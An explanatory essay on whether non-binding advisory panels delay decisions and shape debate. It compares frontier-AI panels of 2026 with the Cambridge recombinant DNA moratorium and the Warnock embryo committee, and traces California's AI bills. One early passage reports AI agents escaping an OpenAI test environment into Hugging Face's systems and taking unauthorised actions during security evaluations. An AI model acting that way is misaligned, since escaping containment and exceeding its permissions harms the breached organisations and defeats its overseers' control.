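# Can Non-Binding Advisory Panels on Frontier AI Delay Decisions and Structure Public Debate?

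## What a non-binding panel can do to a decision

An advisory panel is a group that a government or parliament asks to study a question and report on it, but that has no power to make or block the decision. Whoever receives the report is free to adopt, weaken, reject or ignore it. Names for such panels include royal commission, committee of inquiry, task force and working group. Governments appoint them after accidents and scandals, before large reforms, and when a new technology alarms people before officials have formed a view of it. Since 2024, several governments have turned to panels on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

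Governments keep appointing advisory panels even though they are free to ignore the advice. Writing about Canada, Aucoin (1990) gave three reasons for this in *Contributions of Commissions of Inquiry to Policy Analysis*. Appointing a commission lets ministers put off a decision without being accused of doing nothing. It also gives interest groups and the public a forum that ministers do not directly control. Finally, it produces analysis from people who are, or at least appear, independent of the government, which Aucoin thought was perhaps the main attraction.

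### The alarm of July to November 2026

Some of the newest AI panels grew out of a few months in which the public and politicians paid close attention to AI. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) left a test environment at OpenAI and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. In early August, CNA reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had also taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations (*OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, 2026).

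Counts of the incidents differ widely between sources. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that the companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleged that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly reported 27 cases. As IBTimes UK pointed out in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the figure of more than 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

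On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* President Trump rejected the calls two days later. He asked when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had meanwhile said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

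At the end of the month, technology executives signed a voluntary commitment at the White House to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October, Trump confirmed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as head of a new AI task force, Khaleej Times reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Other governments also remained highly alarmed. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a government committee on AI, UA.News reported in *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico.

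### Kinds of panel

An expert working group is the simplest kind of panel to set up. A minister, governor or president picks a few specialists, who report to that official. Governor Gavin Newsom of California convened one by executive order in September 2026 to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws. Its members included Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins who works on legal and regulatory design for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

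A task force of officials draws instead on people who already run parts of the government. Clayton's group, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Officials know what their departments can carry out, which outside experts often don't. But officials work for the person they advise. Aucoin worried that the executive usually controls how much of the government's internal analysis the public gets to read, and that a finding about what is "feasible" can be little more than a justification for a decision ministers have already made.

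A parliamentary committee reports to the legislature, which appoints it from its own members, normally from several parties. The House of Commons committee that published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report on AI safety, had seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Aucoin was sceptical of such committees because he thought that party discipline constrained them, that few members had the competence to lead policy analysis, and that the committees which did overcome partisanship mostly studied matters far from the government's current agenda. The last criticism does not fit 2026 well, because committees in both Britain and Australia took up frontier AI that year, at the height of the alarm about it.

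A standing scientific panel continues from one question to the next, whereas working groups and task forces usually dissolve once they have reported. A government or an international body appoints researchers to the panel, commonly for fixed terms, and receives their assessments. A similar body is the standing ethics group, such as the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission and issued *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism) in November 2026. The group can start work on its own initiative as well as on request, so the Commission cannot prevent it from advising by not asking. One drawback of a standing body is that a single discipline or school of thought can come to dominate it. Aucoin observed that this had happened to some of Canada's standing councils, and that it was partly why Canada went on appointing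 temporary commissions in fields that standing councils already covered.

The last kind is the citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people chosen by lot. Members hear evidence, deliberate and vote on recommendations. A government, parliament or city council usually commissions the assembly and receives its report.

Research at the University of Oslo on Norwegian and German commissions describes a trade-off between democratic representation on one side and independence, consensus and expertise on the other. Aucoin's ideal commission would have several members, staff from more than one discipline, a mixture of administrators and outsiders, and researchers with some autonomy. It would hold public hearings and publish its background studies along with the report. He conceded that many real commissions fall short of this ideal.

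### How advice without legal force can matter

A non-binding panel can delay a decision. A minister facing an alarmed public has to say something, and she can say that "the panel will report in the spring" without yet committing to anything. The panel also keeps the subject in public discussion, because somebody now has a duty to report and journalists know roughly when. This creates a cooling-off period between an alarming event and a decision, in which attention may fall and evidence may accumulate. A government can use that time to learn, or to let anger fade and share out the blame, and the two look much the same from outside. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat with an AI bill of his own, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as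 public relations.

A panel's deadline affects what it can learn. Aucoin warned that rushed commissions become "consumers, not producers, of intellectual capital", a phrase he took from Lars Osberg. In four months, a panel can collect what specialists already know but probably can't do much original research. So if the evidence improves while a short panel sits, most of the improvement will come from research done outside it.

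A panel also shapes the list of options. This begins before its first meeting, with the terms of reference, the written instructions on what it should study. Newsom asked his group how companies and the state could ensure the shutdown of dangerous models, and the group proposed a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The reported charter of the federal task force covers whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, as well as the consequences of excessive regulation. Politicians can still choose an option that a panel left out, such as the permanent ban on superintelligent systems that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. But if a panel of experts had studied the field and passed over a ban, its supporters would first have to explain why the experts were wrong.

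A panel can also give a debate shared terms and facts. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, notes that policy problems have many attributes and that the way people frame a problem can determine who pays attention to it. The Conversation's *We studied 50 years of royal commissions* makes the same argument. It reviewed Australian royal commissions (formal public inquiries with strong powers to obtain evidence) from 1970 to 2019 and found that the most influential ones had offered a clear and useful definition of the problem. The AI incidents of 2026 show why this matters. When one person counts 27 and another counts tens of thousands, they can argue indefinitely about whether things are getting worse. A panel that settles what counts as a reportable incident gives both sides the same thing to count, even if nobody adopts its other recommendations.

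Politicians can also use a panel to justify either acting or not acting. A minister who wants to act can say that an independent panel recommended it, while one who doesn't can say that the panel has yet to report or that it recommended less than campaigners want. According to IPAA's *New policy influence research highlights clear lessons for practice*, which summarises work by Michael Mintrom and colleagues, leaders can more easily argue for recommendations that fit the prevailing policy narrative. The panel's reputation also matters, because quoting it adds little to a minister's case if everyone regards its members as her allies.

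Finally, a report can give opponents a text to agree on. Simpson (2012) lists, among the purposes of commissions of inquiry in New Zealand, taking a sensitive or moral issue out of the political arena to get non-partisan advice and build consensus. A party that would never vote for its rival's bill may accept the same clauses from a body that included its own side. However, the Institute for Government's *The lost world of royal commissions* credits British commissions on criminal justice with major and lasting changes, but finds that commissions had less influence in disputed areas of social policy and constitutional reform. It's also not clear that the lack of an agreed text was the obstacle in Washington in 2026. By the end of July, Republicans and Democrats had jointly sponsored bills on audits of AI developers and on shutdown mechanisms, and the most prominent opponent of tighter regulation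 was the president.

All of these effects weaken once the panel disbands. ANZSOG notes that a royal commission's powers end when it submits its final report and that nobody oversees what happens next. A response duty partly remedies this by requiring the government to answer the recommendations publicly, usually by a deadline. By convention, the British government replies to Commons select committees within two months, and it can still reject their recommendations but has to do so in writing.

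### Delay of the rule and delay of the activity

Suppose residents of a block of flats complain about holiday lets, and the residents' association appoints a committee to report in six months. If owners may keep letting in the meantime, the association has delayed the restriction. If it suspends all holiday lets until the committee reports, it has delayed the activity. The committee does the same work either way, but in the first case a slow report is worse for the neighbours who complained, and in the second it is worse for the owners.

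The suspension requires a separate decision from appointing the committee, made by someone with authority. That decision is usually harder because it immediately costs identifiable people money. If a government only appoints a panel, existing activity continues, which in frontier AI means development. Clayton's task force can recommend limits, but its appointment does not pause the training or release of models while it writes. Clayton has told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

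The delay a panel causes favours the status quo, and only sometimes favours industry. If the law already forbids an activity or requires a licence for it, a panel on loosening the law keeps those restrictions in place for longer. Whether it is worth delaying either stricter or looser rules depends on what the government could learn and what could go wrong in the meantime.

### Five questions for judging a panel

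Panels on very different subjects become comparable if one asks the same things about each.

1. What was pending when the government appointed the panel? It may have been a bill, a regulation or a funding decision, or nothing more definite than a demand that somebody act.
2. What waited, the rule or the activity, and for how long? The clock should run to the decision, since a report may sit unanswered for years.
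3. What did the panel recommend?
4. What was the uptake? Uptake is how far the recommendations enter laws or official decisions: governments may adopt them, adopt them in weaker form, reject them or ignore them.
5. What is the counterfactual, that is, what would the government probably have decided, and when, had there been no panel?

The main difficulty in measuring a panel's effect, on delay as much as on uptake, is knowing what would have happened without it. For example, there would have been no federal AI law in October 2026 even without the Super Intelligence Force, because the House had only the week of 14 September to act before a break that would last until after the midterm elections, and Trump had already dismissed the calls for a slower pace.

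A law can match a panel's report without the panel having influenced it. In Australia, a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister its early advice on AI on 12 October 2026. Twenty-nine days later the government announced that it would introduce mandatory safety requirements for frontier AI companies, including independent evaluation and prompt incident reporting, and said that these were in line with the committee's early recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) sets out the sequence. The government's response may well be a case of fast uptake.

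The match could have other causes, however. The committee and the government were watching the same incidents and could draw on the same ideas. An American bill already included outside assessment of AI companies in July, and California had enacted a framework for it before Newsom's experts recommended making independent testing compulsory. Ministers can also influence the committee, if its members learn what ministers are planning or recommend what they expect ministers to accept. The government's statement doesn't settle whether the committee changed the decision, because a government that had already made up its mind would also have good reason to cite a committee that agreed with it.

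Timing alone also can't show that a report prompted a decision. Burnham announced his AI committee twelve days after the Commons committee published its report. On the day of the announcement, the government also published a letter in which its own AI testing institute warned him that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. The letter is at least as plausible a cause as the report.

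Specific details are better evidence of a panel's influence. If a threshold, definition or new institution appears first in a panel's report and then in a statute, and nobody had proposed it before, the panel is probably its source. To judge what would have happened without the panel, it helps to look at drafts and ministerial statements from before its appointment, and at comparable governments that faced the same alarm without a panel. A match on something as general as "independent evaluation" is very weak evidence if half a dozen bodies were recommending it that year.

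## Recombinant DNA and embryo research: two panels before AI

Two panels on biological research are old and well documented enough for us to know what came of them. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended certain genetic experiments while a board of residents studied them. In Britain, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported on embryo research in 1984, and Parliament didn't legislate until 1990. British scientists kept working with embryos throughout, so only the legislation was delayed.

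### The Cambridge moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They often put it into bacteria, and in the early 1970s nobody knew for certain what the altered bacteria might do outside a laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the dispute around Boston, describes how biologists themselves raised the alarm, and how many of them agreed in 1974 to defer some potentially hazardous experiments. A year later, participants in a conference at Asilomar in California discussed the conditions under which the work could proceed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds biomedical research, then wrote guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4 (the strictest), and added "biological containment", the use of strains unlikely to spread to humans.

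Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, and in February 1976 it announced a public meeting about the building work in a local newspaper's classified advertisements. The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. But several of Harvard's own biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and on 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story about the dispute. One of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed the story, and Vellucci called hearings. He knew little about molecular biology but had fought Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem.

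At the second hearing, on 7 July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Sources disagree about its scope. Scheffler and *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the American debate, say it covered all recombinant DNA work in the city. An account from the time, in Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, says it covered only experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. The narrower version is probably right. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had campaigned about the hazards, so it had no obvious reason to understate the ban, and the city's instructions to its panel a month later also concerned only P3 work.

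The council extended the moratorium twice. In September it voted unanimously to add three months (Strike, *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*). In January 1977 Vellucci asked for another 90 days and got 30 (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). The ordinance that replaced the moratorium passed on 7 February, exactly seven months after the first vote.

The laboratories lost less than seven months. While the council was deciding how to respond to the board's report, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard department chairman, said that the moratorium would not matter much to Harvard until it finished building. He said in The Harvard Crimson's *Vellucci Calls for Extension of DNA* that MIT's laboratories had been "ready to go for two weeks". If he was right, the city delayed P3 experiments at MIT by weeks rather than months, and at Harvard hardly at all. Meselson had spent most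 of the previous two weeks at Caltech, where he said the same kind of research went on without interference from the city authorities.

### The review board and its report

The council had asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up what became the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) gives his reasons for choosing its members. Some residents had wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutrals, but Sullivan rejected this because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others had wanted biologists and geneticists. He rejected that too, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds.

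Sullivan picked residents from different walks of life, including a nun from a local hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor and a businessman who had once been mayor. His list had nine people, though later press accounts count seven or eight. He chose the members himself, so the panel was not a citizens' assembly, and not every member was new to the argument. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic who later wrote a history of the controversy, was close to Science for the People.

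Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The board could hire consultants, ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans, and advise the city's health commissioner. Members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides much as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. They wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city, Scheffler writes, and they did not address the philosophical questions about genetic engineering. The board also said that, because of its mixed membership, nobody worried about whether the universities would lose grants or researchers if the city banned the work.

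In October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976) urged the board to consider the case for keeping the ban, citing biohazards. Opponents of the research had little reason to want a quick answer, because the ban they wanted stayed in place while the board met.

The board reported on 21 December 1976. It unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions:

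- Every P3 experiment had to use a host organism that the NIH had certified to a level of biological containment known as EK2.
- Institutions had to write a safety manual, train all laboratory staff, check the purity of their host strains and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to find out whether the organisms were surviving inside laboratory workers, including in their intestines, and to report unusual illnesses to the city.
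- Each institution's own biohazards committee had to include a representative of the technicians and an outsider whom the city approved.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) passed by nine votes to none. It made these conditions law and set up a city biohazards committee, which had to review research proposals and visit laboratories. It set a fine of $200 a day, gave the health commissioner power to close an offending facility, and banned any experiment that required stricter containment than P3 with EK2. Vellucci voted for the ordinance after losing his fight for a complete ban. The council had accepted all eight of the board's recommendations, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

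### Whether the Cambridge delay changed the result

Governments rarely adopt a panel's advice this fully, but it is hard to know what the council would have done without a board. In July it had split 5–4 on whether to pause at all, under a mayor who wanted to stop the research. It might have banned P3 work outright or, if one vote had gone the other way, done nothing. Without city action, Harvard and MIT would still have had to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their federal grants.

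The board's influence is therefore easiest to see in the rules that went beyond the NIH's, which did affect scientists. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that the city forbade work the NIH allowed. Melvin Chalfen, the city's new public health commissioner, conceded that he knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions, but he wasn't very sympathetic. He thought that if researchers lacked organisms safe enough to work with, they had a motive to create them.

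The seven months don't seem to have produced much new science. The NIH published its guidelines on 23 June, the day of the first hearing, and according to Cambridge Day, the existing data already favoured the researchers. This fits Aucoin's warning that short commissions mostly use existing knowledge rather than produce more. But a few residents had time to work through what the specialists knew, and they proposed conditions that all nine councillors could vote for. I doubt Harvard could have got the same vote by presenting the data itself.

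The rules nearly disappeared once attention moved on. Another ordinance accidentally repealed them in 1978, and by the following spring the biohazards committee was losing too many members to function. The managers of Biogen, a biotechnology company looking for a site in 1980, then wanted rules. Internal papers quoted by Scheffler show that the company favoured Cambridge partly because the fight over regulation had already happened there, whereas nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do. The council revived the review board to study commercial manufacture, as McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, and passed a revised ordinance in April 1981.

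A second firm, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. It faced a hall of hostile residents, and the city seemed ready to ban the research. The firm eventually chose Cambridge too. Scheffler concludes that firms came to value settled local rules. That seems right but incomplete. Both firms also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and Walter Gilbert, one of Biogen's founders, had earlier taken his cloning experiments to a British government laboratory because he feared that Cambridge's regulations would slow him down.

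### The Warnock Committee and the fourteenth day

The British dispute began in July 1978 with the birth of Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). IVF fertilises eggs outside the body, and scientists could study any embryos that doctors did not transfer to a womb. In July 1982, the government appointed a committee to consider the social, ethical and legal implications of such developments and to recommend safeguards. Its remit excluded abortion and contraception.

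The sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren. Warnock had no scientific stake in the matter. Many years later, in Progress Educational Trust's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule*, she said that opponents of embryo research would not have trusted a committee chaired by a doctor or scientist. Sullivan had thought much the same about Cambridge, but he excluded biologists from his panel altogether, while the British government only avoided having one as chair.

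The committee took evidence from around 300 expert individuals and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that nobody published this evidence or explained how it shaped the recommendations.

The conclusions appeared in July 1984 as the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), better known as the Warnock Report. The committee declined to say when human life begins, which its members thought only looked like a question of fact, and asked instead how it is right to treat an embryo. Opponents of research had told them that an embryo is human, has the potential to become a person and cannot consent, and that no benefit could justify destroying it. Some witnesses regarded it as a collection of cells with no claim to protection. Most supporters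 of research held that an embryo deserves some respect, but that this may be weighed against what the research could achieve.

The majority of the committee took roughly that middle view. It recommended that the law give embryos some protection, that scientists work on them only under licence from a new statutory body, and that unauthorised use be a crime.

This left the question of how long a scientist could keep an embryo alive. On 9 November 1983, the members chose the primitive streak as the biological basis for the limit, according to *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019). The streak is a heaping-up of cells that appears on the fourteenth or fifteenth day after fertilisation, and it is the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper. Identical twins can form up to this point, so until then one cannot say whether the embryo will become one individual or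 two.

The rule, however, counts days. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 Day Rule* credits this choice to Warnock, who wanted a clear limit that a regulator could apply consistently and monitor. An inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records, whereas two embryologists might disagree about whether the primitive streak has begun to form.

An ethics board at the US health department had already proposed a fourteen-day limit in 1979, though it linked the limit to the end of implantation, when the embryo has finished embedding itself in the womb (*Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*). The American version never became law, as Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* notes. Because the proposal came before Warnock's report, the appearance of "fourteen days" in a later British statute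 doesn't by itself prove that Warnock put it there. Better evidence comes from the notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008), where the British government says that the 1990 law followed consideration of her report.

Committee members attached three formal dissents to the report, one on surrogacy and two on embryo research. The social workers Madeline Carriline and Jean Walker and the neurologist John Marshall dissented from the majority's decision to let embryo research continue. Warnock told ministers that the committee had divided over the subjects that caused the public most anxiety.

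### The attempt to ban embryo research

The Warnock committee studied the issue for two years, but its report set off a new round of alarm. In the Lords on 31 October 1984 and the Commons on 23 November, most speakers firmly opposed embryo research, and many drew on arguments against abortion (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011, *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*). One speaker in the Lords objected that the proposals would allow people to sell embryos under licence, freeze them and experiment on them for fourteen days (Hansard, *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*). He treated the fourteen-day limit as a new permission, although the law at the time set no limit.

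On 5 December the Ulster Unionist MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban producing or using human embryos for any purpose except helping an infertile woman become pregnant. The Commons backed it by 238 to 66 on 15 February 1985. It went through committee in March, but on 7 June it failed to get the extra parliamentary time it needed and lapsed.

There was still no statutory regulator, so the Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder of medical science, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which they announced in January 1985 and formed in March. Their motives were partly defensive. An internal MRC memo from November 1984 reported that Norman Fowler, the minister responsible for health, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was thought to be planning to ask the two bodies about urgent self-regulation. The authority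 had no legal force, but it let ministers and scientists say that somebody was supervising the research, which made it easier to postpone legislation.

### What the six years did

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act received royal assent on 1 November 1990, more than six years after the report. It created the licensing body the committee had wanted, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). According to the HFEA's summary, the Act limits embryo research to fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first.

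The wait almost certainly changed the result. In 1985, MPs voted by more than three to one for a ban, and they would hardly have passed the 1990 Act that spring. Fewer than half of all MPs took part in the vote, so it is an imperfect guide to the whole House, but the debates of the previous autumn pointed the same way. However, the committee accounts for only the first two years of waiting. After July 1984, the delay came from the government's timetable and, in Powell's case, a shortage of parliamentary time.

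Settling opinion may explain only part of the change. The committee had itself warned of "real dangers in the law intervening too fast" where there was no clear public consensus. IVF became more familiar as more children were born, and the MRC, which had refused to fund the pioneers of IVF in 1971, decided in 1982 to fund research on it. But much of this softening came before the 1985 vote and concerned IVF as a treatment, which Powell also supported.

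In a poll from April 1985, 32% of people supported embryo research, but 51% did when asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases. Both questions were in the same poll, so the difference shows the effect of the question rather than opinion settling over time. The answers do suggest that, two months after the Commons voted to ban the research, a majority would have supported it if people could be persuaded that it would prevent disease.

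Scientists set about persuading them. Late in 1984, Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt of the University of Cambridge began writing to MPs and newspapers. The MRC later assigned a member of staff to help with the lobbying. In November 1985 the campaigners founded a group called Progress, which won the support of several disability charities. Its briefing to MPs in January 1988 gave five lines to IVF treatment and 28 to "preventing handicap". (Johnson is also one of the two authors of the history that records all this. He has an insider's reasons to think that the campaign mattered, but the account rests largely on archives and parliamentary records.)

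The campaigners' best argument was preimplantation genetic diagnosis, the testing of an IVF embryo for inherited disease before it is transferred to the womb. Researchers had shown in rabbits in 1968 that something like it was possible, yet hardly anyone pursued it in humans until 1986. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the motive for pursuing it was political. Powell approved of such testing, denied that his bill would prevent it, and challenged scientists to name the projects the bill would stop. McLaren's change of mind fits their account. In July 1984 she submitted a pessimistic review of the technique, but by March 1985 she wrote in *Nature* that the means were "almost to hand".

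Five days before the Commons voted in 1990, a team under Robert Winston announced the first pregnancy after such a test. Winston believed the announcement had decisively changed opinion in Parliament. He had lobbied for the research since 1985, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat, but independent scholars also consider the technique decisive.

On this evidence, organisation did more than the passing of time. But the campaigners also had new evidence. In 1985 the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune had told MPs that the technique could not work, and several opponents of research had cited him in the debate. By 1990 continued research had shown that he was wrong. If Britain had suspended work on embryos in 1984, as Cambridge suspended P3 experiments, there would probably have been no pregnancy to announce, and Lejeune's claim would have been much harder to refute.

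People who thought the research wrong in principle gained nothing from this. The Warnock Report described their position as a moral objection that outweighed any benefit, so no laboratory result could have answered it. For them, the six years meant that more embryos were destroyed and the practice became harder to stop. They also had those six years to organise, and in 1985 they too campaigned, with a rally and a letter to *The Times*, but Powell's approval of embryo testing divided them. The chairman of one group of anti-abortion lawyers withdrew his support from the bill because it would let doctors discard embryos with genetic defects. The wait therefore favoured the side whose case could improve with new results.

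### Limits of the comparison with AI

Both panels dealt with only a few laboratories. The P3 question in Cambridge concerned two universities that needed city building permits and federal money, and in Britain only a small group of scientists worked directly on embryos. Even so, some of the American work moved elsewhere, including Gilbert's. An AI company that can train and run models in another state or country can also move its work, and it doesn't depend on research grants.

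The research was also slow enough for the law to stay ahead of it. Until 2016, embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*. For about 25 years, the 14-day limit therefore banned something nobody could do, which must have made it easier for scientists to accept. Once they could keep embryos alive for longer, pressure to extend the limit began, and in 2024 the regulator recommended 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). A panel on frontier AI can't count on the technology taking decades to reach a proposed limit, or even on it staying recognisably the same for six years.

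The British fourteen-day limit was also unusually easy to define and inspect. Embryos develop on a fairly regular schedule, so inspectors can use a dated record to judge roughly how far an embryo has developed. An AI panel can also choose something countable, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. But people worry about what a model can do, and two models trained with the same computing power can have very different abilities.

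## California, 2024 to 2026: two expert panels on frontier AI

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53. After the AI incidents of summer 2026 he asked for expert advice again, and this time the experts took 61 days. Several of their main proposals had been in SB 1047.

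### The vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent frontier models from causing disasters. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, including cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have written auditing standards and adjusted which models the law covered. Operators of computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model.

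The bill would also have penalised a developer whose model killed or injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. Since the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, the maximum for a first offence would have been roughly $10 million or more.

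In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. Finally, he worried about the bill's effect on innovation. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026) lists that reason first when it looks back on the veto.

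Newsom's remaining objection concerned evidence. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Unlike the others, this objection was a reason to convene a panel. A governor can ask legislators to rewrite a bill that covers the wrong models, but someone has to do the missing analysis before a bill can draw on it.

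### The working group of 2024 and 2025

On the day of the veto, the office of the Governor of California (2024) published a set of AI initiatives with a supportive statement from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Li went on to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047 (TIME, *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*). Her appointment gave the bill's supporters a reason to distrust the group, and would make it hard for the bill's opponents to dismiss any regulation she recommended.

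The working group published a draft on 18 March 2025, 170 days after the veto, and its authors invited comments from academics, other experts and interested parties, according to the Governor of California (2025). Ramirez (2025), in *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*, listed four things the group had asked lawmakers to consider:

- requiring AI companies to disclose risks and vulnerabilities
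- establishing an independent third party to evaluate models
- protecting whistleblowers
- assessing whether the government needs a system that informs it of harmful models.

The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared on 17 June, 261 days after the veto, and ran to 53 pages. The panel had incorporated public comments, according to the governor's announcement in EIN Presswire's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, and had sought feedback from more than 60 experts.

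The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended that lawmakers concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. It favoured disclosure because developers know more than anyone else about their own models, and it used the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, to show the harm secrecy can do. It proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also argued that no single threshold could decide which models a law should cover, and that lawmakers should be able to change the numbers as the technology changed and, if necessary, replace computing power with another measure.

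Much of the evidence was newer than the veto. TIME cited a test on which OpenAI's o3 model reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists. It also cited Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released only a month before the report, which the company thought might be able to help terrorists make biological weapons. These results came from outside the working group and would have existed without it. But Newsom had asked for evidence, and by June 2025 there was more of it, most of it alarming. The working group wrote that capabilities had "rapidly advanced" since the veto and warned that the chance to set up effective rules might not last.

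### From the report to SB 53

Wiener already had a new bill in the legislature, SB 53, but at first it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. The version that the Assembly considered that summer dated from 8 July, three weeks after the final report, and required developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. In a July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the recommendations of the Working Group Report". The bill's official subject line still mentioned only CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers.

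The committee then added more of the report to the bill. One amendment required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, which the committee said would carry out the working group's advice on third-party assessment. The audits would not start until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Another amendment required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident, but didn't require them to be able to do so.

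Over the summer, legislators removed the audits and the whistleblower protections for contractors to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue at which the full set of duties applies to a company from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers, and instead had the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. At least one change broadened the bill. The July version defined a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, and the September version lowered that number to 50.

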